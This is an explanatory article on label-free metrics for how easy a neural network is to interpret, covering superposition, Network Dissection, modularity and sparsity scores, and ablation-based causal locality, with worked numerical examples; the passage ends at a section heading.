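# Measuring how easy a learned model is to study without human concept labels

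## What is being measured, and why without concept labels

A neural network is easier to study when a competent reader needs less time and effort to reach a correct, tested account of how it works. The reader can be a researcher, a participant in an experiment, a programmer or an AI agent. Two networks that do the same job equally well can differ in how easily people understand their parts, and researchers want to measure that difference before anyone spends months studying them. One early approach relied on human concept labels, which are annotations prepared beforehand to mark which human concept ("dog", "French text") is present in an input. A label-free metric scores ease of study without these annotations.

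### Weights, units and activations

A network performs a long series of simple calculations. Each *unit* (or neuron) takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a stored *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the unit's *activation*. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

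No one writes a network's weights by hand, so there are no notes explaining what they do. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares someone studying a network to a programmer who has only a program's compiled binary. The weights correspond to the binary, the activations to the computer's memory, and the units (or combinations of units) to unnamed variables. A programmer can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and a weight is just as meaningless to someone who doesn't know what the two units it connects respond to. The analogy also explains why people read weights even though trying inputs and watching outputs is much easier. There are far too many possible inputs to try, but the weights are a finite description of what the network does with all of them.

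Reverse-engineering a network means splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description by changing something and checking the result. Researchers usually repeat these steps several times. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give a standard example in which a language model reads ABABA and predicts B as the next letter. This is partly explained by a few attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Some of these heads locate an earlier A, and others pick up what followed it. Together they form a *circuit*, the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, drawn as nodes and the connections between them. If this account is right, then switching those heads off or fixing them at their average output, a test called *ablation*, should damage the prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe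 point out that a complete account would also cover how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how it gets from the retrieved B to a prediction.

### Why one unit can mean several things

Splitting a network into individual units, the obvious approach, often fails because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets, and another that responds to both horses and dogs, though these have something in common.

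The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on artificial data and found that the networks do this when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Features that share dimensions then interfere with each other.

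A worked example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows why sharing pays. Take two independent features $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and a single unit that stores

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

Later layers can recover the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both readings are exact unless the two features occur together, in which case $h = 0$ and both look absent. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error, summed over the two features, is $2p^2$. A unit that stored $f_1$ perfectly and dropped $f_2$ would have an error of $p$. With $p = 0.05$, the shared unit's error is 0.005 and the dedicated unit's is 0.05. Sharing gives the lower error whenever $p < 1/2$, but it leaves anyone studying the unit with one number that has two unrelated meanings. A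 purely linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Mixed units can occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features and two units, so each feature could have its own unit. If the feature directions are rotated by 45°, each unit responds to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Random starting weights can also lead training to put several features on one unit, even in a layer with enough units for every feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition as a hypothesis.

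Whatever the cause, the usual remedy is to stop treating units as the model's parts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these items *latents* and hope that each has a single meaning. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on a small language model, with 32 latents active at a time.

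### Scoring units against a list

Network Dissection is a clear example of measurement with concept labels. Bau and colleagues merged five collections of annotated images into one dataset, Broden, in which annotators had marked most concepts pixel by pixel. They then treated every unit of a vision network as a detector for each of 1,197 concepts.

For each unit $k$ they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. Let $M_k(x)$ be the region of image $x$ where the unit is above that level, and $L_c(x)$ the region that carries the label $c$. The score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, over the whole dataset:

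$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this overlap exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. This is a low threshold, but Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks is stable at other thresholds. In their comparison, ResNet scored above VGG, followed by GoogLeNet and then AlexNet.

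A unit scores badly if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from Broden's list, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Their own test with human raters suggests how much this matters. They took units that people could interpret and asked raters whether the method's label described what each unit responded to. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the labels. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, although they accepted 82% of the labels that people had written for the same units. The first-layer units were understandable, but Broden had too few colours and textures to describe them.

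Every concept in Broden also corresponds to an English word. A network that sorts images by a simple quantity with no English name would get no credit for it, even if a person could learn to recognize that quantity in ten minutes. Olah raises the same worry about defining a "feature" as something people can articulate, since this rules out any feature that people do not yet understand. Pixel-level annotation is also slow, even for street scenes and furniture, and a network that handles proteins or computer code would need a new list of concepts, written by specialists who may not know what belongs on it.

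### Three grades of "label-free"

Researchers use "without labels" to mean different things. The strictest scores use only the network's weights, its activations, and how these change under ablation. Examples include how many weights are zero and how cleanly the connections divide into groups. Such scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they are the least direct measures of how well a person can understand the network, and a good score doesn't guarantee that the network is easier to understand.

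Other scores use a reader but don't require a verbal description of the concept. Paulo and Belrose show a reader five short passages, four of which activate a given latent, and ask which is the odd one out. People averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) describes a similar test for images, in which participants see examples that strongly activate a unit and then predict its response to new images. This format can also be used in domains where everyday vocabulary is inadequate. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the odd-one-out test to a model of protein structure, where 61 of 141 latents scored better than chance by a conventional statistical test.

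The loosest kind uses written descriptions but no annotated concept set. One language model looks at examples and describes a unit or latent, and another uses the description to predict when it will be active. The success rate is the auto-interpretability score. Paulo and Belrose object that this score mixes up how well the first model writes with how clear the latent is, and that a person may grasp a pattern without being able to describe it. A description can also pass its test without explaining anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) shows this problem in a newer method, in which one network describes an internal state in English and another must reconstruct the state from the text. The text only has to identify the state, so it can succeed without saying what the state does.

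It seems fair to call all of these measures label-free, but only the scores computed from the network alone are free of human concepts. When a person or a language model picks the odd one out, the choice depends on concepts already learned from experience or training data. Familiar concepts therefore still have an advantage over unfamiliar ones, even though nobody has to write down the right concept beforehand.

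### Model, split and reader

A score that appears to measure a property of a model may depend as much on how someone divided the model into parts, or on who interpreted them, as on the model itself.

Bau and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only how a network is divided into parts. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network computes what it did before. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They reasonably concluded that the original units are a special set of directions and that interpretability does not follow automatically from good performance. The experiment also shows that the number of detected concepts cannot be a property of the function the network computes, since that function never changed.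 Anyone who found the inverse rotation could apply it and recover every detector.

Scores also depend on the reader. On the odd-one-out test, where people averaged 65%, Paulo and Belrose found that the small language model Llama 3.1 8B scored 27%, not far above guessing. Scores based on written descriptions depend on even more choices. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the phrasing together account for more of the variation in auto-interpretability scores than the type of SAE does.

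Keeping these apart helps make sense of seemingly contradictory results on whether more capable vision models have more understandable parts. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors were also better at recognising actions in images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automatically scored more than 70 million units from 835 vision models and found that better classifiers had less interpretable units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested six vision transformers with 377 participants and found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark. The first result comes from counting matches with a list of concepts, the second from scoring single units, and the third from asking people about SAE latents. The studies also used different networks, so we can't tell how much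 of the disagreement comes from the measure.

### When a proxy is good enough

Researchers still have to decide which scores to believe. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, the people who would use an explanation do their real task with it, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often without special training, do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal quantity, such as sparsity, as a *proxy* for what researchers care about because the proxy is easier to measure.

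Doshi-Velez and Kim say proxies are most appropriate once somebody has validated them, for example in experiments with people. They allow exceptions when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Neither exception seems a good long-term reason to skip validation here, since asking a volunteer to study a network harms nobody.

Some label-free scores have met part of this condition. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between the odd-one-out scores of a language model and those of people, and Zimmermann and colleagues checked their automatic score in a new experiment with human participants. However, these studies validate only a substitute for people at recognising when a single part is active, which is a small part of understanding a model. A reader who can spot every passage that activates a latent may still not know what the rest of the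 network does with that latent.

For ease of study, the application-grounded level means timing someone as they reverse-engineer a network. A label-free metric passes this test if better scores go with shorter times to a correct account. *Time-to-understanding* is the time a reader takes to reach a set standard of correct answers about a system. The standard has to be the same for every network compared, because a reader who stops at the attention heads in the ABABA example will finish well before one who traces the whole path from input to output. It also has to be demanding enough to rule out plausible but wrong accounts that are quick to reach. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, the highest of which requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Readers also have to be matched on expertise and available time, which Doshi-Velez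 and Kim list among the factors likely to change which explanations work.

The answer matters in practice because, as Zimmermann and colleagues put it, "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Researchers already train networks with most of their weights at zero, a method that Barez and colleagues class as interpretability by design. If sparsity does not shorten the work of understanding, they are optimizing the wrong quantity. Olah makes a similar prediction about modularity, the degree to which a network splits into groups of parts with many connections inside each group and few between groups. In Olah's view, reverse-engineering requires understandable variables, and modularity may then make it easier.

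## Modularity and sparsity: measures computed from a network's wiring

Modularity and sparsity are the oldest candidates for a label-free metric. Modularity depends on where a network's connections run, and sparsity on how many there are. A modular network should let a researcher study one group of units while ignoring most of the others, and a sparse network should leave less to study. The two often come up together, but a network can have one without the other.

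### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat every unit as a node, including the input pixels and the output units. They connect two units in adjacent layers if the weight between them is nonzero, and the strength of the edge, $A_{ij}$, is the absolute value of that weight. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each node is a whole channel (all the units that apply the same filter at different places). The strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter slice that links two channels.

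This conversion discards biases, which are the constants that units add to their weighted sums. It also discards the direction of connections and their signs, so a connection that excites a unit looks the same as one that suppresses it. Signals pass through these networks one way, but *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) notes that most researchers treat them as undirected graphs for simplicity. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) also try a different graph, in which an edge's strength is the squared rank correlation between two units' activations. Building this graph requires data, and it can link units in distant layers that have no weight between them.

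### Two scores for a division

A small graph can show how the scores work. It has eight nodes in two groups of four. Every node has an edge to every other node in its group, which makes six edges per group, and one more edge joins the groups. All 13 edges have strength 1.

The usual score comes from the study of social and biological networks. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, start from a proposed division into groups. Let $e_{ii}$ be the fraction of all edges that lie inside group $i$, and $a_i$ the fraction of all edge ends that belong to nodes in group $i$. If edges ran between nodes without regard to the groups, a fraction $a_i^2$ of them would fall inside group $i$ by chance. Modularity is the excess over chance:

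$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_{ii} - a_i^2\right).$$

In the eight-node graph, 12 of the 13 edges lie inside a group and each group has half of the 26 edge ends, so

$$Q = \frac{12}{13} - \left(\frac14 + \frac14\right) \approx 0.42.$$

For weighted graphs, the same formula works with total strengths in place of counts.

Newman and Girvan report that networks with real community structure usually have $Q$ between about 0.3 and 0.7. In one of their examples, a karate club had split in two, and their algorithms recovered the split from friendships alone, with $Q$ around 0.4 and at most one member misplaced. Values of $Q$ are hard to compare across networks with different numbers of groups, because the maximum for $g$ equal groups is $1 - 1/g$ (Béna and Goodman, 2021, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*). A $Q$ of 0.42 is close to the maximum for two groups (0.5) but less than half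 the maximum for ten (0.9).

Filan and colleagues use a different score, the *normalised cut* or n-cut. For each group $X_i$, let $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ be the total strength of the edges that leave the group, and let $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ be the total strength of all edge ends in the group, so that internal edges count twice. Then

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

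Lower values mean better-separated groups. In the example, one edge leaves each group and each group has 13 edge ends, so the n-cut is $1/13 + 1/13 = 2/13$, or about 0.15. (Some definitions include a factor of ½, which would make it 1/13.) Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups $k$ gives the probability that an edge leads out of its group, if someone picks a group at random and then picks one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's strength.

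Both scores are computed for a given division of the network, and a large network has too many possible divisions to check them all. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman looks for the division that maximises $Q$. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which solves an easier approximation to the problem of minimising the n-cut. They compute the first $k = 12$ eigenvectors of the matrix $D^{-1}(D - A)$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's total edge strength. A node's entries in these eigenvectors serve as its coordinates, and a standard clustering algorithm groups nodes that lie close together.

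A search for modules always produces some division of the network. Newman and Girvan say that their algorithms divide even completely random networks. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with 50 copies in which they shuffle the weights within each layer.

Layered networks particularly need this kind of baseline, because $Q$ assumes that any node could connect to any other. For example, suppose a network has four layers of equal width, and every unit connects with strength 1 to every unit in the adjacent layers. If the first two layers form one group and the last two form another, two thirds of the edges lie inside a group. This gives $Q = 2/3 - 1/2 \approx 0.17$, even though all units in the same layer have identical connections. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that the Louvain algorithm, a common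 method of searching for high-$Q$ divisions, tends to produce groups that span too few layers to be useful.

Ordinary trained networks are often modular by the shuffling test. Filan and colleagues trained five small networks on handwritten digits and set 90% of their weights to zero. All five had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffled copies, with an average of 8.88 compared with 9.18 for the copies. The difference is small. Dividing by the 12 groups shows that about 74% of a typical group's connection strength leads out of the group, compared with 77% after shuffling, so a reader who studied one group alone would miss most of what its units connect to. Inception-V3, a large image classifier, has a much lower n-cut of 2.91, but its shuffled copies have an n-cut of 2.94, so nearly all of its modularity comes from its architecture rather than from training.

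### Why separable groups should be quicker to study

The theoretical case for modularity is older than modern neural networks. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after a few hours those in the same room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and its long-run behavior depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

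A researcher could then work out one group in detail and replace it with a short summary while studying the rest of the network. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search takes fifty billion billion attempts on average, but a click from each dial at its correct setting reduces the average to 500. Reverse-engineering a network similarly requires fewer checks when a researcher can test a hypothesis about one group without first having correct hypotheses about all the others. Suppose each node in the eight-node graph is either on or off. The whole graph then has 256 configurations. One group, together with the single outside node it connects to, has 32, so checking the two groups separately takes 64 cases.

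Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, lists comprehensibility among the expected benefits of modular programming, because people should be able to study a program "one module at a time". But Parnas observes that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were highly modularised. The benefits depend on where the boundaries between modules go. Parnas's rule, now known as *information hiding*, is to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to build each module so that it hides one of these decisions from the other modules. A programmer can then use a module without knowing how it works inside.

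These arguments carry over to neural networks only in part. In the heat example, a weak link has a weak effect, but in a network of ReLU units, a small weight can be enough to switch a unit from inactive to active, and later layers can amplify the difference. The number of edges between two groups is also a poor measure of how much a reader must know about one group to understand the other, because a single connection can carry a finely graded signal and twenty can carry copies of the same one. Nor did anyone choose the boundaries in a trained network to hide anything. $Q$ and the n-cut measure how weakly the groups are connected. Simon's argument requires weak connections, but they don't establish that one summary value per group is enough, as one thermometer per room is in the heat example.

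### Sparse weights and sparse activations

Simon also argues for sparsity with his "empty world hypothesis". Most things interact only weakly with most others, so a tolerable description needs to mention only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. Upadhya and Cohen (2024) make the same point about models in *NeurCAM*, where they summarise earlier criteria for interpretability. A model with fewer nonzero parameters has fewer components for a user to analyse.

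The simplest measure is a count. For a network with $N$ weights, write $\lVert w \rVert_0$ for the number that are not zero. *Weight sparsity* is the share that are exactly zero:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert w \rVert_0}{N}.$$

*Activation sparsity* applies the same formula to the activations of $n$ units on one input $x$, and researchers usually average it over many inputs:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert h(x) \rVert_0}{n}.$$

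In the sparsest language models trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero (99.9% weight sparsity), compared with 1 activation in 4 (75% activation sparsity).

Weight sparsity and activation sparsity don't imply each other. A unit connected to every unit in the layer below can have a bias so negative that it is active on only one input in a thousand. A unit with a single positive weight, from a unit that is always active, can be active on every input. Mixture-of-experts models are a large-scale example of sparse activation with dense weights. They send each input through only a few of their many sub-networks, but Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

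Weight sparsity shortens the list of things that could activate a unit, and this list applies to every input. Activation sparsity shortens the list of units to consider on one input, but the list may change with the next input. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide only activation sparsity. If an SAE has 32 active latents on an input, a reader has only those 32 to examine, but there is no limit on how many latents in one layer influence a given latent in the next. Gao and colleagues object that circuits built from SAE latents are readable partly because they abstract away computations that nobody fully understands.

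Exact counts fail when values are small but not zero. Gao and colleagues ran into this when they measured the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Its entries are rarely exactly zero, so they used kurtosis, a graded measure. Three such measures are common. For $n$ values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\mu$, they are

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt n - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt n - 1}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac1n \sum_i (x_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac1n \sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2\right)^2},$$

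$$\text{Gini} = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{|x|_{(k)}}{\lVert x \rVert_1} \cdot \frac{n - k + \frac12}{n}.$$

Here $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, $\lVert x \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares, and $|x|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute value. The Hoyer measure runs from 0, when all values have the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values lie far from the rest. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs from 0 to $1 - 1/n$.

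These measures can disagree widely. Suppose one of 100 values is 10 and the other 99 are 0.1. The exact count gives no sparsity, because none of the values is zero. The Hoyer measure is 0.89, close to its maximum, and the Gini coefficient is 0.49, about half of its maximum. The kurtosis is 98, and it would still be 98 if the 99 small values were exactly zero, because the formula subtracts the mean. A claim that one network is sparser than another is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the measure.

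### The same edges, arranged differently

The eight-node graph has 28 pairs of nodes and 13 edges, so 15 possible connections are missing. Suppose someone removes all 13 edges and puts them back between pairs chosen at random. The sparsity doesn't change, but the number of edges between the two original groups rises from one to about seven on average, because 16 of the 28 pairs join a node in one group to a node in the other.

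For a fair comparison, the search should be allowed to look for new groups in the rewired graph. The table gives the scores for a division into two groups of four nodes, by the number of edges between the groups, when each group has half of the edge ends.

| Edges between the groups | Share of connections missing | $Q$ | n-cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
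| 5 | 54% | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 54% | −0.04 | 1.08 |

A good search will usually find a way to divide the eight nodes into two groups of four with fewer than seven edges between them. It will almost never find a division with only one edge between the groups, because only about 1 in 67,000 arrangements of 13 edges allows it. In most other arrangements, a reader who tries to study four nodes alone soon has to study the other four too.

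Trained networks can be sparse without being modular, too. Filan and colleagues trained some of their digit classifiers with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero by adding their total absolute value to the loss, and then set 90% of the weights to zero as before. These networks were about as accurate as the ones trained without the penalty, and equally sparse. Their n-cut averaged 10.06, so about 84% of a typical group's connection strength led out of the group. Untrained, unpruned networks scored only slightly higher, between 10.2 and 10.4, while shuffled copies of the L1 networks scored just 2.72. Probably the penalty leaves a few strong weights among many tiny ones, and shuffling breaks the graph into small, nearly separate pieces by scattering the strong weights that training had connected.

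A low n-cut can also be misleading. Some networks trained with another common penalty, on squared weights, had an n-cut close to zero because a few small groups of units had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues judged that these scores gave no information about most of the network, so they retrained until the score was clearly above zero.

### Scores that change when the function does not

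Multiplying the input to a ReLU unit by a positive number $c$ also multiplies its output by $c$. So if we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, the network still computes exactly the same function, but the edge strengths and the scores computed from them change.

We can see how much by adding an extra ReLU unit in the middle of the edge that joins the two groups of four. The unit receives a connection of strength 1 from the first group, sends one of strength 1 to the second, and counts as part of the first group. The n-cut is then 0.14 and $Q$ is 0.43. Rescaling the unit with $c = 10$ changes the incoming strength to 10 and the outgoing strength to 0.1. The network still computes the same function, but the n-cut drops to 0.01, which looks like a much cleaner division, while $Q$ drops to 0.39, which looks like a slightly worse one.

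When Filan and colleagues added a penalty for poor clustering to the training process, training could reduce the penalty just by rescaling units. To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden unit after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias always had the same combined size. Comparisons between finished networks also need a convention like this. Rescaling can change the graded measures, but not the count of nonzero weights, because it never changes which weights are zero.

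### Groups of units and what they do

Simon's argument also needs the groups to do different jobs. Otherwise a reader can isolate one and still have no simple account of it. Béna and Goodman tested this in networks whose modularity they could set directly. Each network had two densely connected halves, and each half saw a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even, or one of each. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and learn just one bit from the other half. If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the halves exists, then

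$$Q = \frac12 \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) measured specialisation in networks split into two halves. With 100 units in each half, two of their three measures barely rose until modularity $Q$ passed 0.49, just below its maximum of 0.5. When they repeated the test with 25 units in each half, they found only weak specialisation even with $Q$ above 0.4.

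The formula suggests that this happens because $Q$ measures the connections between groups relative to those inside them, so large groups can score well and still exchange a lot of information. The eight-node graph reaches a $Q$ of 0.42 with one edge between its groups. Two halves of 25 units reach the same $Q$ with $p = 1/12$, which is about 52 connections in each direction, even though one bit would have been enough. In the 2025 experiments, the number of connections between the halves was the main influence on specialisation in networks with separate inputs, so it may be worth reporting alongside $Q$.

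These halves existed before training began, so the result may not apply to groups that form during training. Hod and colleagues studied such groups by running spectral clustering on ordinary image classifiers and comparing each group with 19 random sets of units from the same layer. For unusually many groups, removing the group hurt accuracy more than removing a random set did. However, the typical group was not always more important to accuracy than a random set, and in ResNet-18 it was slightly less important. A single image could often activate a whole group strongly, which suggests that its units respond to related things, but the groups did not specialise in particular classes of image. Groups found from the weights alone did about as well as groups found from activations. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for choosing sets of units to study further, but acknowledge that it does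 not show what any group does.

Soligo and colleagues include a comparison of wiring and activity in their score. They measure a group's isolation as the strength of its internal connections divided by the strength of all its connections, which would be 6/7 for each group in the eight-node graph. They then divide the same units again, based on which activations rise and fall together, and add a term for how well the two divisions agree beyond chance. A network scores well only if both divisions produce the same groups.

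Even this combined score treats single units as the network's parts. The random rotation that Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet left its function unchanged, but such a rotation would also fill in nearly all the zeros in a sparse layer and blur any groups in its graph. Training alone can also hide groups in this way. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks and tested whether they could damage either of two tasks while sparing the other. In networks with tanh activations, the separation score was 0.00 for groups of units chosen by how much each task drove them, and 0.08 for the best grouping found by search. It rose to 0.37 after a suitable rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear transformation. The two tasks used largely separate directions, but each direction was spread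 over many units, so a graph of the units would show little sign of them. Saha and colleagues found the rotation by training it on the correct outputs for both tasks, which aren't available to someone who doesn't yet know what tasks a network performs.

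## Causal locality: how far the effect of changing one part spreads

Scores such as $Q$ and the n-cut use a network's wiring to estimate which parts influence each other. A researcher can also measure this influence directly by changing one part and recording what else changes. *Causal locality* is the degree to which such a change affects only a few other parts, or affects the network's behavior on only a few kinds of input. It should make a network easier to study, because a researcher has fewer places to look when working out what a part does.

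### An ablation, step by step

The most common intervention is an ablation. The researcher runs the model on an input and records the output. Then they run it again on the same input, but overwrite the activation of one chosen part and let the later layers continue from the new value. For a part $i$ with activation $a_i$ and a replacement value $v$, the effect on input $x$ is

$$E_i(x) = \left| f(x) - f(x \mid a_i := v) \right|,$$

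where $f$ is some measure of the output. For language models, $f$ is often the probability of the correct next word, or its *logit*, the raw score from which the model computes that probability.

The part changed can be as large as a layer or as small as a single weight. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that the obvious choices may be wrong, because attention heads, like units, can respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may extend over several layers.

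The researcher also has to choose the replacement value. Suppose a unit's activation is 5.2 on the current input, 4.8 on another input and 5 on average, and the unit feeds straight into the output with weight 1. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0 and changes the output by 5.2. *Mean ablation* sets it to the average and changes the output by 0.2. *Resample ablation*, also known as activation patching, uses the value from the other input and changes the output by 0.4. The researcher can also add random noise to the model's input and use the resulting activation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider mean and resample ablation more principled because these methods keep the model closer to its normal activations. Both methods remove only the information that varies between inputs.

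Overwriting a unit changes what every later part receives from it. A more precise intervention changes only what one later part receives from the unit, which amounts to ablating a connection.

Rescaling a ReLU unit can change wiring scores such as the n-cut, but it doesn't change the effect on the output of ablating the unit, whether by setting it to zero or to its mean. Rotating a layer's units does change ablation results, because it changes which parts there are to ablate.

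### Locality across parts

Let $E_{ij}$ be the average change in part $j$'s activation when someone ablates part $i$, divided by the normal spread of $j$'s activation so that rescaling $j$ makes no difference. If $G_i$ is the group that contains $i$, the share of the effect that stays inside the group is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G_i,\, j \neq i} E_{ij}}{\sum_{j \neq i} E_{ij}}.$$

Suppose that ablating a node in the eight-node graph changes each of its direct neighbours by 1 and changes nothing else. Six of the nodes have three neighbours, all in their own group, so they score 1. Each of the two bridge nodes has three neighbours in its own group and one outside it, so it scores 3/4.

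Real effects spread beyond direct neighbours. If the effect halves with each step, the six ordinary nodes score only $3/4.25 \approx 0.71$ and the bridge nodes $3/5.5 \approx 0.55$. If it doesn't fade at all, it is spread evenly over the other seven nodes, and every node scores 3/7. A score therefore means little unless the researcher says how far they followed the effect. In a layered network, effects travel only towards the output, so the sums should cover only later parts.

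There is some evidence of causal locality in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. In their examples, removing one attention layer hardly changed what most other attention layers contributed to the answer, although one later layer contributed more. The contributions of many later MLP layers, which consist of ordinary units and alternate with attention layers, also changed. The researchers tracked only each layer's contribution to the answer's logit, so they could have missed changes in other information.

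### Locality across inputs

A part may influence many others and still matter on only a few inputs. To measure this, a researcher can ablate it on $N$ inputs and sort the effects from largest to smallest, $E_{(1)} \geq E_{(2)} \geq \dots \geq E_{(N)}$. The share of inputs that accounts for 90% of the effect is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N} \min \left\{ k : \sum_{r=1}^{k} E_{(r)} \geq 0.9 \sum_{r=1}^{N} E_{(r)} \right\}.$$

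Suppose that ablating a part changes the output by 1 on 20 of 1,000 inputs and by 0.001 on each of the others. The effects add up to 20.98, so 19 inputs are enough to reach 90% of the total, and $S_i$ is 1.9%. If the change on each of the other 980 inputs is 0.01 instead, still a hundred times smaller than on the first 20, $S_i$ rises to 70% because so many small effects add up. Reporting a second cut-off at 50% of the total helps to catch this, since the shares there are 1.1% in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

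A low $S_i$ doesn't guarantee that the affected inputs have anything in common, so researchers also compare different kinds of input. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For every example, they picked out the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that a model loses on task $A$ when someone ablates the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, the *specificity gap* for task $A$ is

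$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the average gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. For circuits of single units, the gap was 29.4 points. A second method of estimating the effects gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

The units that mattered changed from one example to the next, which limits the apparent advantage of studying single units. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of an example's own circuit when the parts were heads and blocks, and 3.9% when they were units. Studying heads and blocks can therefore be done once for a whole task but reveals little about what sets that task apart, while studying single units means starting again with almost every example. In the one model where Li and Subramani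 tried SAE latents, these were about as specific as units and only slightly more consistent.

### Testing a whole circuit

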